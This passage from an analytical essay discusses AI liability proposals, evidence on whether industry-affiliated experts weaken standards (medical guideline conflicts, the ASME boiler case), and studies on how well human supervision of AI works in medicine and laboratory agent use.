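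Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to do both. Kierans and colleagues, however, argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. A record of finding a danger and fixing it helps a company in court, but a record of finding it and releasing the model anyway could be disastrous. The company does not know which record it will have when it decides whether to investigate.

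### Rival proposals

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis for liability and change it gradually. Courts would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. They would also let a case go to a jury without further proof of breach if the model's conduct closely resembled an intentional wrong or crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. Omar could then rely on the break-in itself, without having to find out which alert the staff had missed. He would still have to prove causation, and the developer holds most of the evidence, which is the main objection to any system based on fault. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts cannot fix everything and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

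Kierans and colleagues put more weight on voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice. They want NIST to strengthen its framework with practices from nuclear power, such as recording the reasons for accepting a risk and showing that staff engaged with safety problems instead of just completing forms. This would give juries a firmer basis for judgment than a company's own promises, without new liability law. But it works only if the standard is demanding. If developers persuaded NIST to set a weak standard, compliance would protect them in court without making anyone safer.

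The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the design and safety decisions are hidden inside a company. It compares frontier development to blasting and storing explosives, for which the law already imposes strict liability. Its model bill would apply when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims could sue directly, and the bill would void contracts that pass the cost on to a developer's customers. Omar would benefit only if the attack met one of these thresholds.

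Under this rule a developer could not escape liability by showing that it had followed its framework or NIST's guidance. It would also have less reason to keep its promises vague, since it could be liable without breaking one. The main objection is that the rule could discourage developers from releasing useful models. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer would earn $2 billion, and would cause $3 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and so would not release it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to benefits that go to other people. The objection weakens as the possible harm grows, but a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance, so for very large disasters the deterrent would not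 be in proportion to the harm.

Under another proposal, a state would license private bodies to inspect and certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, originally took this approach. Private inspectors could pay for scarce expertise and update their tests faster than a legislature could. The protection would also give a company less reason to avoid looking for risks, since telling its certifier about a problem would be safer than leaving it for a plaintiff's lawyer to find in the company's files. Kierans and colleagues suggest a public version, in which a federal body certifies developers and the law caps their liability, as American law has done for nuclear operators since 1957.

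The main objection to certification is that certifiers would depend on developers for their income. If developers could choose their certifier, strict certifiers would lose customers to lenient ones, and the state might discover this only after an accident. It could then revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but too late for the people already injured. Illinois's auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but passing an audit there does not protect a developer from lawsuits. Under the certification proposal, Omar could lose his claim because of a careless inspection.

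## What is the evidence that industry-affiliated experts weaken standards?

People with a stake in the outcome helped write many of the standards described so far. For example, most of the experts Corporate Europe Observatory identified on the EU's AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Critics often conclude that such experts weaken standards.

A well-known theory supports the concern that industry-affiliated experts weaken standards. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why the public seldom stops them. Suppose a weaker standard would save five companies $20 million each and cost 100 million people $2 each. The public would lose twice as much as the companies gained, but each company could afford a full-time lobbyist, and hardly anyone would spend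 a day at a committee meeting to save $2. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies both ideas to AI.

Stigler's model mainly covers strict rules that keep new competitors out. Later scholars also count weak rules as capture, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). This makes the theory harder to test, because a critic who treats both strict and lax standards as signs of capture can find it anywhere. Wei and colleagues use a stricter test, which also requires that industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter adds that a rule may match an industry's wishes without being captured, since an industry and the public can want the same thing, as airlines and passengers both want planes that don't crash. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues repeat his point in *Honest Brokers in AI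 Regulation* (2026).

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of who attends | Interested people took part | Whether they changed anything |
| Interviews | How insiders think influence works | How often it succeeds |
| Tracing proposed wording into the final text | A firm probably got what it asked for | Whether the change made the text worse |
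| Comparing outcomes with and without conflicted authors | Whether the two groups reach different results | Whether money caused the difference, and who was right |
| Company records and sworn testimony | What someone intended and did | How common such cases are |

### Conflicts of interest in medicine

The best comparisons come from medicine, where many committees have judged drugs and companies' payments to doctors are often public. Drug companies had paid all 27 people who wrote Japan's 2020 guideline on rheumatoid arthritis, a total of about $3.7 million over five years, according to Murayama (2023), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines*. Such payments make bias plausible, but a doctor who takes a company's money may still give the same advice as one who doesn't.

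A 2020 Cochrane systematic review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, found 21 studies that compared the advice in documents with and without conflicted authors. Guidelines with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device in question. If 40 of every 100 guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, about 50 of every 100 with conflicts would. But this estimate comes from only 86 guidelines, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69 (37 to 68 guidelines in the example), so the data are also compatible with no effect.

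The ratio was 1.20 for both drug advisory committees and narrative reviews, and 2.62 for opinion pieces such as editorials. Each of these intervals also includes 1, which would mean no difference. Combining all four types of document gave 1.26 again, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the reviewers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it mixes editorials with official committee reports.

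Another explanation is that the documents differed in other ways, which was a risk in 15 of the 21 studies. Suppose one drug works well and sells so widely that its maker has hired most specialists in the field, while the maker of a drug that hardly works has hired few. Guidelines on the good drug will have more conflicted authors and more favourable recommendations even if nobody is biased. A company may also prefer to hire doctors who already like its drug.

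Cochrane nevertheless advises readers to prefer guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. A later article, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, cites only the estimate for guidelines and calls the influence of conflicts uncertain. A modest bias seems more likely than none, since all four estimates are in the same direction. But the ratios don't show that the favourable recommendations were wrong, because some of the drugs presumably deserved them.

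Professional interests may matter as much as money. One study in the review covered 12 breast cancer guidelines. Those that a radiologist helped write were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, which radiologists carry out (ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Twelve guidelines are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to examine doctors' and engineers' rules on AI as critically as those of technology companies.

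### The votes that did not count

A Japanese committee on gout and high uric acid compared the recommendations of its members with and without financial conflicts of interest. Eight of the 26 members could not vote on three questions because they had financial ties to drug companies. The questions were whether to give drugs that lower uric acid to patients who also had kidney disease, high blood pressure or heart failure. As an experiment, Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues asked these eight to vote anyway (*Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, 2023).

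| Patients with | In favour, of 18 without conflicts | In favour, of 8 with conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 17 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 2 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 |

The members with conflicts of interest were, if anything, more critical of the drugs. Half of them voted firmly against use in heart failure, compared with two of the other 18 members.

This is encouraging, but the conflicted members knew that researchers would analyse their votes, which gave them a reason to look strict. The committee's rules also let members with moderate payments join the discussion, where they could have swayed their colleagues before the vote. The two groups would then agree even though the conflicts had affected the result. On kidney disease, nearly all the independent members were already in favour, so the votes could hardly have revealed a bias towards the drugs. Hisatome and colleagues,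 three of whom declare payments from drug companies, conclude only that financial conflicts may not always influence recommendations.

These findings apply only loosely to AI standards. Many of the conflicted doctors received fees or grants on top of their main job, while an engineer on an AI standards committee may earn their entire salary from a company that has to follow the standard. That gives the engineer a stronger incentive to weaken the standard, although other committee members can take this into account if they know who the employer is.

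The AI guidance from the American Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards contains no declarations of interest, so anyone checking its authors for industry payments would have to look elsewhere. The usual American source, a federal database called Open Payments, covers makers of drugs and medical devices, so it would probably miss fees from a company whose AI software does not count as a medical device.

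### Disclosure, recusal and independent chairs

Medical bodies mostly rely on three remedies for conflicts of interest: authors disclose their interests, members with conflicts don't vote, and the chair and ideally a majority of the committee are free of conflicts.

Disclosure warns readers but does not change the text, and it depends on authors being honest. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline included a disclosure statement. Public records can reveal some omissions. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* compared disclosures in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards with Open Payments records and found that one author had not declared a research payment of more than $10,000.

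Recusal removes a conflicted member's vote, but the member can still influence the discussion unless they leave the room. An independent chair can limit this by deciding who speaks and who writes the first draft. The chair of the diabetes guideline was close to independent and had received $129 worth of food and drink in 2018 and nothing in the next two years. But 13 of the guideline's 25 authors had financial conflicts during that period.

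Organisations that produce clinical guidelines often break their own conflict-of-interest rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* compared the policies that organisations reported with the guidelines they published. Of 41 organisations that required most committee members to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Of 47 that banned direct industry funding of guidelines, three had issued a guideline that disclosed such funding.

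These figures show poor compliance with the remedies, but not how well the remedies work when committees follow them. The best test would be to randomly assign conflicted and independent experts to committees that review the same evidence. Until someone shows otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that removing conflicted people from drafting does more than listing their interests afterwards, because only removal can directly change the text.

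### What insiders say about AI companies

For AI, much of the evidence comes from interviews. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. They also interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer and experts in Europe, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

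| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as steering officials towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information about AI systems | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewers showed interviewees a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts measure informed opinion, not how often companies got their way. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when a rule goes against the public interest.

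Most were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep competitors out. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter to newcomers when training a model costs a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer suggested a motive that fits both theories. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

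The same staffer observed that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Standards committees deal almost entirely with such details. Another interviewee suspected that some companies were deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. These accounts are good leads for investigators, but an anonymous suspicion is weak evidence against any particular firm.

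*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible methods of regulatory capture into 27 types and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The types range from bribery to publicly complaining that rules are unfair. A company that complains may fail to change anything, so an instance of a method does not show that capture occurred, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Two people read each article separately and at first fully agreed on only 21 of the 100, though they later resolved their differences through discussion. The list of types could help an investigator decide what to look for, but the number of instances mostly reflects how journalists cover the industry and how broadly the researchers defined the methods.

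### Following words into the rules

A company's proposal that can be traced into the final text is better evidence. Suppose a draft standard requires developers to test a model before release, a company asks for "should test where feasible", and the final version uses those words. The company probably caused the change, unless others asked for the same thing. A researcher would still have to show that the new wording was worse, since the original might have required a test nobody knew how to run.

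American federal agencies publish their proposed rules, the comments they receive and the final rules, so researchers can compare all three. Tran and colleagues report mixed results for regulation in general. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which had more data, found that they did. But Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, probably to protect the rule in court.

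Tran and colleagues examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic that scholars call information capture. They studied 2,664 comments about AI, submitted in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, after excluding short comments and mass mailings. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate.

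This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with citations. It is weaker evidence that they lack an information advantage, because a developer can describe an unpublished test without citing anything. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as private meetings. The study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to one.

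The same method would work for some AI standards. A researcher could trace a company's wording through the public drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but not through the EU's harmonised standards, whose working drafts are confidential. A researcher could also compare the published drafts of the EU's code of practice to see what changed. Critics blame the developers' private workshops for those changes, but to support that claim they would also need to know what the companies asked for there.

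### The boiler case

The clearest proven case of an insider misusing a standards committee predates modern AI. A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to a set level. The code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel began selling a cutoff with a short time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer from M&M.

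John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The US Supreme Court described what happened next in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. Hardin worked for an insurance company, and that company's controlling owner bought M&M within the year. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no. Another M&M vice president sent the letter.

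As was routine, an ASME employee passed the letter to Hardin, who had helped write it and could answer it alone as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. Hardin warned in his reply that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. The employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery, and M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

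The reasoning was wrong, because a manufacturer can allow for the delay by placing the sensor higher. If the water fell by 2 millimetres a second and the delay lasted 10 seconds, an extra 20 millimetres would be enough. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded that the code did not ban time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold everything except its right to sue for scrap value.

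Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. M&M and Hardin's employer settled for $725,000 and $75,000, but ASME went to trial and lost. The Supreme Court rejected its argument that it should not have to pay because it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Hardin had apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe he spoke for ASME, and customers took the letter seriously because of ASME's reputation. The Court also reasoned that if a society were liable only for what it had approved, it would be better off knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. Making ASME liable would give it a reason to prevent abuse across all its committees, which it had the power to do.

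Three justices dissented. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million, although an appeals court had since ordered the damages recalculated. Justice Lewis Powell feared that nonprofit societies would stop answering questions. Instead, ASME began publishing the questions and its replies, and it corrected a few replies after reviewing them. Other standards bodies could do the same at little cost.

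The case proves that an affiliated expert abused a standard to hurt a competitor. James and Hardin made the code seem stricter than it was, as Stigler's theory would predict of a dominant firm, so the case is not an example of industry weakening a standard. M&M seems to have valued James's committee work more generally. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping him because he was good at getting code-writing committees to "legislate" for the company's benefit.

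The Court assumed that most ASME volunteers ignore their employers' interests, and one case cannot show whether that is true. But this scheme was hard to detect. ASME investigated after a newspaper story in 1974 and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the letter. His role became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee the following year. The lack of similar proof about AI committees is therefore only weak evidence that they have no such schemes.

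### Why committees need industry experts

The boiler case also shows what people in industry know that other drafters may not. A drafter who had never worked with boilers might require the fuel to stop the instant water drops below the sensor. But water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so without a delay, a sensor like Hydrolevel's would keep shutting down a boiler that had plenty of water, and an annoyed operator might disconnect it. Hydrolevel added the delay to prevent these needless shutdowns. A committee without anyone from industry could have banned the delay by mistake, with the same result as the scheme.

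Regulators value this kind of knowledge. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who highly valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Wei and colleagues consider industry's expertise particularly important for AI, where outsiders have limited insight into the most advanced systems. Some companies may also want sensible rules because unworkable ones are bad for business.

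Excluding everyone with a conflict could leave a committee with too few experts. That rule would have cut all 27 authors from Japan's rheumatoid arthritis guideline. A sensible compromise is to let industry experts give evidence and comment on drafts, while people without a stake write the text and make the final decision. This works only if the independent members know enough to recognise a self-serving claim. The former congressional staffer recalled that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to a hearing, where they mixed useful information with points that suited the company. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research independently of companies.

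### Capture as an accusation

Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that make them are sincere, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A partner at that firm also joined the attack on the Coalition for Health AI, whose product-testing plans could have raised costs for the startups the firm invests in. Such a motive is a reason to check the facts carefully, but it does not make the accusation false.

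Opponents of regulation also use capture as an argument for fewer rules. R Street, a think tank that generally favours free markets, warns that established companies can use AI rules to raise their competitors' costs. It says sincere safety campaigners help them by persuading lawmakers to focus on possible harms. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This fits better with the concern that capture weakens rules, because if R Street's concern were the main danger, large developers should be pressing for strict rules in private too.

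*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because AI companies or professions whose work AI threatens, such as medicine, law and teaching, might capture it. This is a fair point, as the American Medical Association's campaign against licensing AI as a physician illustrates. But moving decisions to private bodies does not remove the danger. James and Hardin turned the code of ASME, a private body, against a competitor.

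Dickinson thinks legislatures should rarely pass new laws for a technology and should mostly leave disputes to courts applying general rules such as negligence. Judges are harder to lobby than committees, and they can compel people to give evidence, a power Hydrolevel's lawyers could call on once they had sued. But courts often look to professional guidelines and industry practice, which come from the doctors and developers themselves.

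## Does requiring a human to supervise AI work?

Whoever drafts them, most professional standards for AI rest on one safeguard, a person who checks the output. The American Medical Association wants a qualified physician to be able to override the system. Engineers must keep responsible charge of whatever they seal, and the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These rules assume that the person will notice when the AI is wrong and do something about it. For that, the person needs:

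- competence, meaning enough skill to judge the work without the AI's help;
- time to examine each output;
- independent information, such as the original scan as well as the AI's description of it;
- authority to refuse the output without fear of punishment;
- feedback on errors, including the ones they missed.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system drafts 100 radiology reports a shift, and 3% contain a serious error. Over 250 shifts, that makes 750 serious errors. A checker who catches 90% of them misses 75, and one who catches 40% misses 450. Both checkers sign every report, so both satisfy a rule that requires only a signature.

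Time can matter as much as skill. A checker with 100 reports to review in an eight-hour shift has 4.8 minutes for each. If a careful check takes eight minutes, the better checker can finish only 60. If the other 40 go out unchecked, about 1.4 errors a shift reach patients, nearly as many as the worse checker misses.

A checker who misses more errors also underestimates how often the AI is wrong. Someone who finds 1.2 errors per 100 reports may conclude that the system is wrong about 1% of the time, when the true rate is 3%, and so feel safe checking less carefully.

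### Doctors who received faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half, chosen at random, got the model's real advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

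Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in gave average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% to doctors offered sound advice and 73.3% to those offered flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained planted errors, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

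However, the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a system that made serious errors in half its cases.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. The software generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some, chosen at random. Doctors listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not.

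When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the AI's answer, and 38.8% of the time if not. Much of what looks like blind trust may therefore be doctors and the software making the same mistakes on hard cases. The 17-point difference suggests some automation bias, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

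A common proposal is to have the AI explain its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The gains from seeing only a diagnosis (5 points) or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

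Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31% when they saw only the diagnosis. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so better advice may explain part of the gain. The ranked list seems to have been harmful when the model was wrong, because radiologists then chose its first suggestion at least 63% of the time.

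These experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps patients directly. If the error rate in the report example fell from 3% to 0.5%, even the worse checker would miss only 0.3 errors a shift. But people may check less carefully when errors are rare, and so catch a smaller share of them.

### Loss of skill

The American College of Physicians warns about deskilling. The best-known evidence on it comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but the study covered only procedures that doctors did without it. Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795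 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something other than the software may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have missed more. The detection rate with the software was 25.3%, also lower than before doctors had it. This supports the workload explanation, because it would be odd for AI to have harmed doctors' skill so much that they did worse even with its help.

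A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used the software and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from the original 31.9%.

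The two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for about half their procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that switches its AI off, but not one that keeps using it and depends on doctors to catch what it misses. The Norwegian result also does not rule out some harm, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

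Loss of skill would matter because skill is some protection against bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

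| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. The people AI helps most may also be the worst at checking it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

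### Where people and AI did well together

Supervision can work better when the person forms an opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned whether the doctor or the AI assessed the case first, and the AI then set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. Among doctors who went first, seeing the AI's view improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

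Yet the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve doctors' work, but not that doctors improve the AI's work, which is the premise of a supervision rule.

It also shows that the AI's opinion can easily stop being independent of the doctor's. When the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a doctor types in a hunch and the AI agrees, it may only be repeating the hunch.

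A supervisor can also do damage by overruling good advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, gives the hypothetical example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who manage 80%. If, among 100 patients, a doctor corrects five of the AI's ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it in six other cases, the patients get 11 wrong diagnoses instead of ten. The doctor is most useful when they have information the AI lacks, such as a symptom nobody recorded.

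The largest trial suggests that fewer human checks can be safe if they go to the right cases. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one system or the other, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

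HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. A radiologist might have caught many of these cancers earlier. The result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. However, the trial measured the performance of the whole system, not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

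Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy AI less than the experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers could not tell from the specialists' notes which specialists had its help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors who copied sensible suggestions might have written much the same notes, and the trial included no planted errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

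### Engineers and programmers

Experiments that plant errors in AI work and count how many the checker finds seem much rarer with engineers and programmers than with doctors. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers use AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. A small mistake by an agent can alter data or delete files before anyone notices.

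The researchers could supervise an agent at three points. Before it starts, they can limit its task and permissions. While it works, they can watch for serious failures, and afterwards they can reconstruct what it did. Data & Society considers all three necessary but limited. If an agent is cleaning a dataset, for example, the most reliable precaution is probably to give it a copy and keep the original out of its reach. That protects the original even if nobody is watching. But the agent could still drop valid measurements from the copy, and someone would have to compare it with the original to find them.

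Fieldwork in one laboratory can't establish how many mistakes such checks catch. Programmers have an advantage over many doctors because they can test a program by running it. But the test is independent evidence only if the AI didn't write it, since an AI that misunderstood the task could write both a faulty program and a test that the program passes. People also defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

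### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it. Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems.

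The argument is that when critics object to an agency's plan to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, the agency replies that an official will make every final decision, but the official has too many cases to examine each one properly. Hindi (2025) reports in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* that Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". When the algorithm harms someone, the official who approved the decision gets the blame, and the vendor and the managers who chose the system can avoid it.

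Another scholar, Madeleine Clare Elish, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The Alabama case about heart-screening software fits the description, because the developer escaped liability by leaving final decisions to doctors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also gives some support to the claim about adoption, citing research in which putting a person in the loop made people more willing to use AI but possibly made the decisions less accurate.

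A poor check is still better than none if the hospital would have used the AI anyway. Even the worse checker in the report example stops 1.2 serious errors a shift, or 300 a year. But suppose the hospital is deciding whether to adopt the AI, and radiologists who write their own reports make one serious error per 100. AI with the better checker would cut this to 0.3, and AI with the worse checker would raise it to 1.8. A hospital that assumed every checker was good would adopt the AI in both cases, and with the worse checker its patients would have been safer without it. Green's argument is therefore strongest when the promise of supervision persuades someone to deploy a system and nobody has measured how well the supervision works.

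Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed supervision works. The public would then review and approve the plan. This process would have exposed the hospital's mistake, but it would be slow, and it suits public agencies better than private companies, whose customers don't vote on what they sell. It also couldn't replace the person who sees each case. Reviewers might approve the system that advised Ella's doctor, but only someone looking at her treatment could notice that the dose was wrong for her.

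Supervision also fails when the supervisor has no power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Formal authority may not be enough either, because people hesitate to overrule a system if they expect to get in trouble when the system turns out to be right.

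The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it made decisions by itself wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is a useful precaution, and organisations can take it while keeping human checks. The hospital would have to ask how three serious errors a shift would affect patients if the radiologist caught none of them, and it might then demand a better system before buying.

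### Which standards measure supervision?

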